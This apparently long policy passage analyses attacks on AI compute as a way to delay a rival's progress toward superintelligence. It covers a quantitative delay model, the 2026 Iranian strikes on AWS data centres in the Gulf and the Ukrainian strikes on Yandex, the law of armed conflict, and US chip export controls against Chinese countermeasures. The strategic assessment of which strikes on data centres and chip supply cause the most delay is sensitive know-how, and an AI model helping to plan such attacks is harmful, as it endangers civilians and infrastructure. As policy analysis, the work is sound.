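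A 2026 quantitative model of the United States and China estimates that a serious attack on compute would delay a rival by roughly one to five years. If the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence, the delay is at most three years in every scenario modeled.

### The model's inputs

The model starts with a capability target, such as superintelligence or AI that outperforms human AI researchers. It expresses the target as an amount of "effective compute", which reflects software efficiency as well as the quantity and quality of chips. If a better algorithm lets developers train an equally capable AI with half the computation, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute.

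The model then uses forecasts of how much compute each country will have and how it will be spread across sites. China has about 14 per cent of the world's compute on the estimates used, and the model assumes this share will fall to 9 per cent by the date of an attack as China loses some of its access to foreign chips. Software progress is forecast separately, but it depends partly on compute because researchers need computers to test their ideas, so destroying data centres slows it too.

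The last input is the share of a country's compute that an attack destroys. The model removes that share, recalculates when the country will reach the target, and compares the new date with the original one. Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence will take, so the model is more reliable for comparing kinds of attack than for estimating how many years of delay any one of them would cause.

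### Three classes of strike

| Class | What the attacker does | Effect on the target date |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Destroys the largest data centres or disrupts the supply of chips, but not both | Little delay from hitting data centres, even if 90% of compute is lost; up to nearly ten times as much from hitting supply, if the attack comes early |
| Medium | Does both at once | A similar maximum delay, but one that holds up better as the target gets closer |
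| Maximal | Does both, then keeps destroying 90% of new compute as it comes online | The longest delay |

The maximal strike works best partly because extra compute brings diminishing returns to research. A project slows only slightly when it loses the first tenth of its computers, and it stops when it loses the last tenth. But this kind of strike is an open-ended air campaign, and a government that began one against a nuclear power would have to expect a war long before it saw the full delay.

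### Why replacement limits the delay

Destroying existing computers achieves little if planned construction continues. Suppose a country's stock of compute grows 2.5-fold a year, and its leading project will succeed once the stock is twice today's. Without an attack, the project would succeed in about 0.76 years. If an attacker destroyed 90 per cent of the stock today, it would succeed in about 1.16 years, roughly five months later. Destroying the entire stock would add only two more weeks.

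The country was going to build one and a half times its present stock of computing hardware over the next year. The attacker has destroyed a great deal, but less than the country was about to add.

An attacker could instead cut the supply of new chips. The table compares the delays from destroying 90 per cent of the existing stock, reducing all later additions by 90 per cent, and doing both. The top row shows an attack made early, when the project still needs ten times the compute that exists, and the bottom row shows one made almost at the last moment.

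| Compute needed, relative to stock when attacked | Time left without an attack | Delay from destroying stock | Delay from cutting additions | Delay from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 30 months | 1 month | 29 months | 30 months |
| 2 times | 9 months | 5 months | 22 months | 30 months |
| 1.1 times | 1 month | 8 months | 8 months | 30 months |

Cutting supply delays the project far more if it is done early, when most of the compute the project will use does not exist yet, while attacking data centres delays it somewhat more if done late. Doing both causes the same delay whenever it is done, because the country is left with a tenth of the compute it would otherwise have had, and its compute takes two and a half years to grow tenfold.

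The 30-month estimate is probably too high, because a real chip industry would recover and software would improve in the meantime. If better algorithms halved the compute needed every year, the delay from the combined attack would fall to about 17 months. This correction is slightly too large, since a project left with a tenth of its computers would also find better algorithms more slowly.

### Early attacks are harder to justify

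The best time to attack the supply of chips is years before a rival reaches superintelligence, but that is also when there is least evidence that it will, so leaders would have to risk a war based on a forecast. If they waited until the rival had models of obvious military importance, it might already have installed most of the compute it needed, and they would have to hit the data centres as well. States that attacked nuclear programmes had the same problem, since their successful strikes came long before the target was close to a bomb.

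Waiting also makes the attack larger. The modeller conservatively expects several dozen targets, some of which would need more than one hit. Dozens of strikes on the territory of a nuclear power would be very hard to present as a limited action. An attacker might present the attack that way and offer talks if a handful of strikes could gain several years. Some of the chip industry is also in countries that have no part in the race, so attacking it would make further enemies.

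Destroying a rival's computing capacity would be harder for China than for the United States. America has much more compute to destroy, and China's armed forces are less able to operate far from home. China also depends on imported chips, so an attack on the American supply chain would damage its own AI industry. This is a serious problem for MAIM, which relies on the state that is falling behind to threaten the leader. China might still be able to sabotage American projects by other means, but it could not easily back that up with a threat to destroy the hardware.

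### Giving the surviving compute to one project

A country's compute is normally split among competing companies, which use much of it to serve customers. After an attack, a government with the legal power could take most of the surviving compute and give it to the leading AI developer. In the model, that company receives 90% of the surviving compute and of everything built afterwards, and uses all of it for AI research. This almost cancels the delay from a medium strike.

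Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and its leading company has 20 of them. If the company uses 37 per cent of its share to serve customers, as assumed in the model, it has 12.6 units left for research.

| Share of national compute destroyed | Units surviving | Units for the leading project after centralisation |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no centralisation | 100 | 12.6 |
| 50% | 50 | 45 |
| 75% | 25 | 22.5 |
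| 90% | 10 | 9 |

The attacker would have to destroy 86 per cent of the country's compute before the leading project had less for research than it started with. A weaker attack could speed the project up. For example, China might blockade Taiwan to slow American AI and prevent a concentrated national project. The blockade could alarm Washington enough that it started such a project and gave the leading company more compute than the blockade had taken away.

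The government could have centralised its compute without being attacked, but the attack changes the politics. Companies that would have gone to court to keep their computers might give them up after a missile strike, and voters might accept this too.

A country that had already centralised its computing capacity could offset less of the loss by reallocating what remained. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, predicts that China will probably concentrate its chips in very large clusters of 100,000 or more, so that at least one Chinese laboratory can come close to American ones. China would then have less left to reallocate after an American attack, and more of its compute would be in a few places. The United States has more room to reorganise because several of its companies each have large stocks of chips.

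Centralisation would probably be slower in practice than in the model, where it can happen in the same month as the attack. The surviving chips would be spread across many buildings, some unsuitable for training large models. Racks of AI chips use between 30 and 250 kilowatts each, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, and those above 100 kilowatts need liquid cooling, which older data centres lack. A government therefore could not move the best chips into just any surviving building. It would also be taking computers from businesses and public services during a national emergency.

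### Construction, power and staff

The model assumes that the country under attack keeps building data centres as planned. Private investors might stop funding them, because few would pay for data centres that an enemy had shown it could destroy. The government would then have to finance construction itself. In the first example above, stopping construction for a year would lengthen the delay from about five months to about 17.

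The war with Iran has tested this assumption only mildly. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), written in April by an economist who called his claims tentative, concluded that a long closure of the Strait of Hormuz would probably not derail compute growth but could slow data centre expansion. Axios' *Supply chain cracks constrain AI boom* (2026) was more pessimistic. The largest cloud companies were committing about $650 billion to American AI infrastructure that year, and an analyst at the rating agency Moody's noted that they were assuming the supply chain would stay intact. Iranian attacks in March had hit the source of about 30 per cent of the world's helium, which chipmakers need. If a distant war can cause shortages like this, a direct attack on the chip industry would surely disrupt construction far more.

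An attack that damaged the electricity supply as well as the computers could leave a rival with replacement chips but no power to run them. Even in peacetime, companies wait for grid connections despite strong financial reasons to hurry. Using a financial model of data centres, the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, found that how soon a site starts running affects its returns more than energy costs or tax incentives do. A year's delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life.

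Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, examine these dependencies more broadly, using a model that links AI chips to electricity, water, data and skilled workers. Each can limit growth, and each takes a different time to expand, so a country with plenty of chips may lack the power or water to use them. They define AI sovereignty as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies, and propose measuring it by the share of the nation's compute and leading models that comes from its own sources.

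In this model, two rivals each try to increase their own resources while degrading the other's. They can use force, cyber operations, economic pressure and diplomacy, or stir up existing local opposition to data centres and the power projects that supply them. An attacker may therefore be able to slow construction, which limits the delay in the compute model, without destroying any buildings. Skilled staff are another weakness, because training more of them is slow and expensive.

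A country can also use foreign resources when its own run short. An American project that lost its data centres might shorten the delay by renting computers from an ally. The ally would have to agree, though, and its data centres might also become targets.

Clancy and Naugle do not estimate how long any of this would take. Their model is a map of causes and effects that they have not yet turned into a simulation, and they call the growth curves they draw from it notional. The model gives good reason to think that an estimate based on compute alone could be too low, but it does not show by how much.

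### Software progress

Faster software progress shortens the estimated delay. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews several reasons developers need less compute over time, including better algorithms and smaller models that learn from larger ones. Adapting an existing model typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used to train it. A project whose trained models survived an attack could keep improving them on a small part of its former hardware, though probably not all the way to superintelligence.

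The compute model includes software progress and assumes that AI will speed it up as it takes over more of the research. This is the main reason no attack in the model can hold back a determined country permanently. If software progress were slower, or depended more on large experiments, destroying compute would cause a longer delay. But superintelligence would also be further off, so the attacker would have less reason to strike.

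### Cheap attacks on single facilities

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) claims that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for over six months. Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the American government on AI security. In November 2024 they visited a data centre with former special forces operators and intelligence professionals. One operator estimated that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key part of the site's infrastructure. When asked how long repairs would take, the head of security answered, "A year? Six months at least."

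The TIME journalist Billy Perrigo reports in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that the brothers also learned of a real attack on a component of a similar data centre, and that the attack would have shut the centre down for months if it had succeeded.

The estimate comes from one operator's judgement and one manager's quick answer about a single site. The published version leaves out the method, so outsiders cannot check it. Harris and Harris say that simple, cheap additions could block the least expensive versions of the attack. They may have found a real weakness in 2024 that careful owners have since fixed.

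Even if the claim is right, shutting down one building would not necessarily delay a country. A $2 billion facility is worth about 0.3 per cent of the spending on American AI infrastructure that Axios reported for 2026. Its loss would matter much more if it were training the leading model, but the developer could save its work elsewhere and move to another site. An attacker could easily afford to attack dozens of sites, but would find it much harder to do so before the owners noticed and protected the rest.

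Suppose the attacker still managed to put 90 per cent of the country's compute out of action for a year. In the first example above, where the project needs twice today's stock, the project would reach its target only about three months late, when the repaired machines came back. New data centres opened during the year would have made up most of the loss.

This again depends on construction continuing, and here Harris and Harris have a stronger argument. Many important data-centre components are on back order for years, and China makes a large share of them. American owners who suddenly needed replacements would compete with the builders of new sites for the same parts, and Chinese suppliers might find reasons to deliver late. The brothers therefore think a cheap attack could set an American project back by months or years. The government could use special powers to get parts to the most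 important sites faster, but other sites would have to wait.

They also want security good enough for the United States to identify an attacker, so that it could credibly threaten to retaliate. At present China could probably deny responsibility for cheap sabotage, but an attack it denied would not work as a warning.

### What the attacker could do with the time

Bombing a rival's data centres would make it harder to catch up, to negotiate or to give researchers longer to make AI safe, which are the reasons a government might attack. If China struck American data centres and the United States retaliated in kind, China could end up further behind. Negotiators would have to ask the victim to accept inspections by the country that had just attacked it, and the victim would have strong reasons to evade them.

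The victim would probably also rebuild under military control. Delaney mentions that the United States could continue under attack by using hardened underground data centres and spreading training across several sites, but says this would take a lot of time and money, which might let China catch up. As in Iraq after Osirak, a second attack would be harder. Officials running the rebuilt project would probably prioritise weapons and defences over safety research. If they reached superintelligence two years late, they would have little reason to be generous to the country that had delayed them.

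## Iran's 2026 attacks on data centres in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Two were in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and one in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, considers this the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

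### What Iran hit, and whether it meant to

Amazon first said that "objects" had struck a data centre in the UAE, "creating sparks and fire", 404 Media reported. This left open the possibility that debris from an intercepted missile or drone had hit the building by chance. A day later Amazon said that drones had "directly struck" two facilities in the UAE and that a drone strike "in close proximity" had damaged one in Bahrain, according to the statement quoted in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war*. The strikes caused structural damage, the sites lost power, and water used to fight the fires did further harm.

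The two direct hits in the UAE were probably deliberate, because hitting two of Amazon's buildings by accident would be a strange coincidence. The damage in Bahrain, where the drone missed the building, is harder to judge. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because it hosted work for the US military, a claim on which Amazon declined to comment, Tom's Hardware reports. But the Guards had an incentive to present a near miss as a precise attack, because it would make their later threats more frightening. Amazon has not attributed any of the damage in either country to debris.

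### How long the services were down

AWS divides each of its regions into at least three "availability zones", which are separate sites within 100 kilometres of each other. If one zone fails, the others are supposed to take over its work. The first attacks disabled two of the three zones in the UAE. Bahrain lost one zone in March and a second in April, which took the whole region offline. AWS said the damage there "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

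Spare zones work well against accidents because separate sites rarely have accidents at the same time. If two zones each had a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given month, and the failures were independent, both would fail in the same month about once in 10,000 months. This calculation doesn't apply to attacks, because an attacker can choose to hit both zones.

The disruption at first seemed localised and limited, according to WTOP News' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). It affected some banking operations, and Dabo's *Iranian drones strike Amazon sites in Middle East* (2026) also lists online shops, payments and logistics. Amazon stopped billing affected customers and urged them to move their work to other regions.

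Most did so in time. In mid-September AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or in one of the UAE zones, as Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports. AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

An outage of more than six months is consistent with the repair time that Harris and Harris heard at an American data centre. However, Amazon was trying to repair buildings in a war zone, and it had little reason to install expensive machines that Iran might hit again. Its customers could also move their computing to dozens of other regions around the world. A country whose leading AI project depended on a few large sites at home would have fewer places to move its computing.

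### Iran's later threats

In late March the Revolutionary Guards published a list of 18 companies they might attack, including G42, an Emirati AI company. The list also included Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple, Google and Meta, and the Guards told employees to leave their workplaces, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

In April Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE, a $30 billion computing cluster that G42 is building in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI, Oracle and other partners. They released a video with a map purportedly showing the site. Its location was not public, but two people familiar with the project confirmed it to Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, published in The Straits Times). The site is close to Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked during the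 war. Iran is not known to have hit Stargate itself.

In July Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data centre in Bahrain with cruise missiles, in retaliation for an American strike on an unfinished Iranian nuclear power plant. TechSpot found no independent confirmation. The Bahrain region had already been offline for months, so the continuing outage did not show that the attack had happened.

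In October, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of Iran's parliament, announced a "Persian Gulf Data Authority" and extended the threats against companies to anyone who finances or hosts them. He warned governments and investors not to give money, land or energy to AI and data companies "aiding invasions or killing children", according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026).

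### Why Iran attacked

Iran said it attacked the data centres because the companies were helping its enemies fight. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) puts much of the blame on Washington for using Gulf data centres for military as well as commercial purposes. The US military uses AWS, including to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, but it has not disclosed whether the attacks affected its operations.

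Iran also wanted to make the war expensive. Its forces attacked refineries, oil exports and tourist attractions in neighbouring countries, and Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) treats the attacks on data centres as part of the same strategy of answering military strength with economic damage. Cloud services suited this strategy because one building can support many businesses.

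MAIM relies on a different motive, the fear of a rival's future strength. Iran was also already under heavy bombardment, and neither the UAE nor Bahrain could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Its attacks are good evidence that a state at war will hit commercial data centres in a third country, but little evidence of whether China would risk a war to stop an American training run.

The threat to Stargate comes closer to MAIM because the cluster is meant for advanced AI. Yet Iran threatened it as one American-linked asset among many, and Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said its purpose is to connect Emirati government agencies and businesses to the best models. Destroying it could still slow American companies that were counting on its capacity, whatever Iran's motive.

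### How companies and governments responded

The UAE is reconsidering how it builds data centres. Stargate is the first gigawatt of a planned 5-gigawatt campus covering 26 square kilometres, but Reuters' sources say the rest will probably become a network of sites across the country instead. Officials are considering underground halls, with the most sensitive data inside mountains. The new design includes drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment, and probably blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling. None of this is final, and G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned.

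A network of smaller sites can serve customers about as well as a single campus, but training one large model across distant sites is harder because the chips have to exchange data constantly. The new, dispersed layout might therefore protect banks and government services better than it protects a training project.

Construction on more than $100 billion of large AI projects in the Gulf has mostly continued, despite a sharp rise in insurance costs, EnterpriseAM reports. Microsoft announced in September that it would invest more than $10 billion in the region by 2030, although only $2 billion of that was new. Some developers' boards have become more cautious about further commitments. A *Wall Street Journal* article, partly reposted by BenLurkin (2026) in *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone*, reported that OpenAI had still not signed a lease for its share of the Abu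 Dhabi campus. OpenAI told Reuters it was making good progress there.

The United States has encouraged construction to continue. In July the Trump administration allowed G42 and American companies operating in the UAE to obtain advanced AI chips without export licences. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who opposed building American AI data centres in the region even before the war, told EnterpriseAM that protecting them is possible but expensive. Jammers and nets are fairly cheap, but missile defences and underground buildings could remove much of the profit.

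Gulf states have also made recovery harder by requiring companies to keep sensitive data inside the country, so customers may be unable to move it abroad in a crisis. In Tiền Phong's *Tham vọng lớn của vùng Vịnh mắc kẹt giữa làn đạn Iran*, Frederic Schneider of the Middle East Council on Global Affairs recommends keeping copies outside the region while retaining legal control over them.

### When a data centre is a lawful target

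The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions contains the standard test for which objects an army may attack. The object must make "an effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it must offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. Neither Iran nor the United States has ratified the protocol, but most governments and lawyers regard this definition as binding on everyone.

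A data centre that runs an army's targeting software can be a military objective even if most of its customers are civilians. One that serves only banks and shops normally cannot, because on most readings of the law, damage to the enemy's economy is not enough. The United States takes a broader view and includes some economic targets that sustain a war effort. American ownership does not make a building a military objective, so including a company on a list of 18 does not show that any particular site it owns is one.

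Cloud computing makes the second condition hard to judge. If an army can move its software to another region within minutes, destroying the building may gain the attacker very little. The attacker may also not know which building holds the software.

Even when a data centre is a lawful military target, the attacker must take precautions to limit civilian harm and must not attack if the expected harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A hospital losing its systems could weigh heavily in that comparison. Lawyers disagree about whether destroying data counts as damage to a civilian object, which affects how they would assess the permanent data losses in Bahrain and the UAE.

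In November the Iranian news agency Mehr claimed that a data centre serving both the economy and military aims no longer has the immunity of a civilian facility. This is partly right, since military use can make a site a lawful target, but the limits on civilian harm still apply. Iran's claim about Bahrain, if true, could establish military use, but there is too little public evidence to judge whether Iran kept within those limits. An attack made in retaliation must still meet both requirements, and the protocol forbids its members to attack civilian objects in reprisal.

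A state that attacked an AI project in peacetime to stop it would first need a legal basis for using force. The United Nations Charter permits force only with the Security Council's authorisation or in self-defence against an armed attack, and training a model is not an armed attack. Many governments accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but far fewer accept preventive action. The attacker would also have to pass the targeting test. It could argue that "purpose" includes intended future use, but it would struggle to show that destroying a general-purpose model that no army had yet used would bring a definite military advantage.

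### Attacks on AI training sites

The nearest thing to an attack on an AI training project took place in Russia. Between 8 and 11 October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit three data centres owned by Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, at Sasovo, Kaluga and Vladimir. Sasovo housed two of the three supercomputers that Yandex uses to train its AI models, and Vladimir housed the third. Russian strikes have damaged or destroyed data centres belonging to at least eight Ukrainian companies since 23 September, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers*.

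The Sasovo data centre stands on the grounds of a machine-tool plant that supplies the defence industry, and The Kyiv Independent could not establish whether the data centre or the plant was the target in *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack*. The two later strikes make it more likely that Ukraine was targeting the data centres. President Zelensky did not explicitly claim the attacks, but said that Russia had been hitting Ukrainian data centres and that "we always respond in mirror-like fashion", quoted in The Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*.

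Retaliation explains the attacks better than fear of Russian AI, because nobody could reasonably have seen the supercomputers as a bid for dominance. The best of them ranked 19th in the world in 2021 and would now rank about 101st, and Western sanctions prevent Yandex from upgrading it.

Estimates of the damage differ widely. The news outlet T-invariant expected a delay of years, in an article that Meduza republished as *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026). It said soot had probably entered the machines through cooling systems that use outside air, so cleaning them could take months and replacing damaged Nvidia chips years. On 26 October Yandex announced that all three supercomputers were undamaged and that it had moved them to safer places, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company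 Says* (2026).

T-invariant's specialists inferred the damage without seeing it. Yandex's account is more direct, but no outsider has confirmed it, and the company had customers and investors to reassure. The machines were still offline when Yandex made its announcement, so the attacks put them out of use for at least two weeks. If the chips did survive, a fire that closes a data centre may delay an AI project only for as long as it takes to move the chips.

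There is no publicly documented case of a state bombing or sabotaging an AI training project to stop it. This is fairly strong evidence that no state has launched missiles or drones at such a project for that purpose, since large fires at data centres are hard to hide. It is much weaker evidence against covert sabotage, which an AI company might mistake for an ordinary technical failure, much as Stuxnet went unrecognised at first.

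## Chip export controls and China's countermeasures

Governments worried about a rival's AI progress have mostly responded by withholding chips or the materials to make them. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. China has responded by withholding minerals, keeping out American products and subsidising its own chipmakers. Refusing an export licence kills nobody and can be reversed quickly, so leaders order economic denial far more readily than an attack. There is much more evidence about economic denial than about sabotage, although tariffs and domestic politics influenced many of the decisions.

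### How the controls of October 2022 work

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, announced rules to keep China from buying the best AI chips or making its own. Exporters need a licence for anything the rules cover, and BIS would normally refuse one for China.

The original test multiplied a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. A chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training large models, scored 4,992 and just reached the data limit. Nvidia therefore designed the A800 for China. It calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged only 400 gigabytes a second. In October 2023 BIS dropped the data limit and added a test of performance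 relative to chip area. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scores only about 2,400 but has plenty of fast memory, so it runs trained models well.

The equipment limits are meant to stop China from making the chips it cannot buy. They cover machines for making advanced memory and processors at 14 or 16 nanometres and below (smaller numbers indicate more advanced manufacturing). BIS also required American citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before supporting advanced chipmaking in China. Ambrose (2022) reported that this put staff already working there in immediate danger of breaking the law.

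Most advanced chips come from factories outside the United States, so BIS relies on the foreign direct product rule. The rule requires a licence for a foreign-made chip if its maker used certain American technology or software, or a plant whose essential equipment derives from them. Practically every advanced chip factory meets one of these conditions. A Taiwanese manufacturer may therefore need US permission to make a powerful chip for a Chinese customer, even if the chip never passes through the United States. The US government relied mainly on persuading the Netherlands and Japan to adopt their own controls on chipmaking machines, which both did in 2023.

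### Whether the controls answer a Chinese bid or serve an American one

BIS justified the rules by citing China's use of advanced chips in weapons and in surveillance that violates human rights. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had described a broader aim in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). The United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but for advanced chips, Sullivan said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". The export-control lawyer Kevin Wolf called the speech "a transformational document" in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*.

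The controls can be seen as a response to a Chinese bid for AI dominance. Sullivan described a competitor determined to overtake the United States and willing to spend almost without limit. In 2017 China's government had announced a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. If officials feared that AI would shift the balance of power towards China, withholding chips was a mild way to prevent it. But wanting to lead an industry, as the United States also does, is weak evidence of wanting to dominate other states.

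The export controls can also be seen as part of an American bid for AI dominance. Under a policy of keeping the largest possible lead, no lead would make the United States safe enough to stop. CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023) describes the October rules as "designed to freeze" China's advanced chip production and supercomputing, so the gap would grow as long as American companies kept improving. Amodei's entente strategy also includes denying chips to adversaries. Janet Egan, a researcher at CNAS, argues in *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) that the country with the most compute may gain a self-reinforcing advantage that others find increasingly hard to overcome.

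Most plausibly, American officials wanted the chip controls to protect their lead over China, and had set no limit on its size. The controls were probably not a deliberate attempt at a decisive strategic advantage, since few officials were planning for superintelligence in October 2022, before ChatGPT existed. A government seeking such an advantage would also be unlikely to sell its rival better chips, as Washington later agreed to do. Sullivan denied in 2023 that the controls were a technology blockade, but Chinese officials could reasonably find an unlimited American lead threatening whatever the motive.

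Official language has since made the threat sound greater. In November 2026, BIS announced restrictions on "advanced super intelligence (SI) chips", its new term for ordinary AI chips (BIS, 2026). The new term is unlikely to persuade Beijing that the policy has modest aims, though it is not evidence that the United States is close to superintelligence.

### The H20, the H200 and remote access

Since 2025 Washington has tightened, loosened and again tightened the controls. The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and told Nvidia three months later that it could resume them (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In December Trump also agreed to sales of the H200, which scores more than six times as high as the H20 on the measure BIS uses. Washington never allowed sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling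 AI chips to China despite US approval*.

BIS began reviewing H200 exports case by case in January 2026. Under the conditions listed in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sold for use in the United States, an independent American laboratory had to test the chips, and the US government collected a 25 per cent tariff as they passed through the country.

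The United States approved far more chips than China received. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent got permission to buy more than 400,000, according to Reuters' sources cited in Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*. But AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" so far. Beijing licensed some imports in August. By November several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 chips, while about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland.

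On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China, without explaining why. It had sold $2.4 billion of them in the previous quarter. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, that would be about 96,000 chips, so either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the Hong Kong stock as sold or the figure of 600,000 is too high. Probably tens of thousands legally reached the mainland.

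Chinese companies can also rent American chips in other countries. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre in the world that gives companies based in China access to more than a set amount of computing power. The rule also covers chips already installed, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The limit is equivalent to about 750 H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is roughly a third of the comparable chips that the Chinese company DeepSeek said it used to train its V3 model in 2024.

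The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely routes for smuggling, though it exempts chips for American companies there. The rule may be vulnerable in court. BIS used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside its rules, and had asked Congress for a law giving it authority over remote access, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

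Washington politics explains these changes better than any new assessment of Chinese AI does. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, although it was formally a Commerce Department rule. Days earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned over a relationship with a former executive of a customer under investigation for possible smuggling. Huang had lobbied Trump to allow sales to China, and within two weeks Trump had helped him get his job back.

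### China's use of minerals

China's strongest countermeasure is to restrict exports of minerals whose supply it controls and other countries need. It produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, which chipmakers use, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Beijing responded to wider American chip controls in December 2024 by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, it restricted exports of seven rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets.

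Beijing widened the rare-earth controls that October, soon after Washington extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. Trump and Xi agreed a truce in South Korea at the end of the month. China suspended its new controls and the gallium ban for a year, and the United States suspended the extension of its blacklist. This is the clearest case of a countermeasure leading to relief from an American export control. But the October 2022 limits on chips and equipment stayed in place. It is uncertain how much China's mineral controls contributed to Trump's decision on the H200, since Huang was also lobbying for it.

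Despite the truce, China still forbids exports of these minerals to American military users, and its rare-earth shipments remain far below their earlier level, according to Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026). American officials therefore still have reason to pay for mines and refineries outside China, which would eventually weaken China's leverage.

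On 17 November 2026, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted with its rule on remote access to advanced semiconductors, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A week later, it extended the suspension of its ban on gallium exports to 27 January 2027. In VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, said the new date roughly matched the end of the tariff truce.

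Beijing had good reason to wait. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero argued in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that Trump was Xi's best option for limiting further controls, because others in the administration were driving them. A cut in rare-earth exports would have ended the truce and might have united Washington against China, so threatening to withhold minerals is most useful to Beijing when it does not have to follow through.

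### Measures against American products, and limits on people

China has also restricted American chips and companies. In 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying memory chips made by Micron. In 2025 regulators questioned Nvidia about alleged security risks in its H20 chip and discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. These measures gave Chinese suppliers more customers but did not make Washington relax its rules.

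On 5 August 2026, Beijing tightened export controls on drones and their components, began a security review of imported printers and copiers, and put six American entities on its countermeasure list. China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026) describes the package as a reply to American restrictions on Chinese companies. The package is not known to have led to any concession, and Washington tightened its chip rules three months later.

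The limits on H200 imports probably matter more to Chinese AI than any of this. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that ByteDance and Tencent could each buy up to about 100,000 of the chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. This preserved the domestic market for Chinese chipmakers while giving Chinese AI companies access to American computing power abroad. The November rule threatens that compromise because a Chinese company's foreign data centre may now need an American licence.

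Beijing also restricts the movement of people and companies. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. In January 2026 the Commerce Ministry began examining Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that Chinese founders had moved to Singapore. Such measures discourage other founders from leaving and make it harder for American companies to acquire Chinese expertise, but they do nothing to relieve a shortage of chips. Nobody has published good evidence of how many people have stayed because of them.

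### What the controls have done to Chinese AI

China has about 14 per cent of the world's compute, much less than the United States. The gap is consistent with export controls working, but American companies also spend far more on data centres than Chinese ones do.

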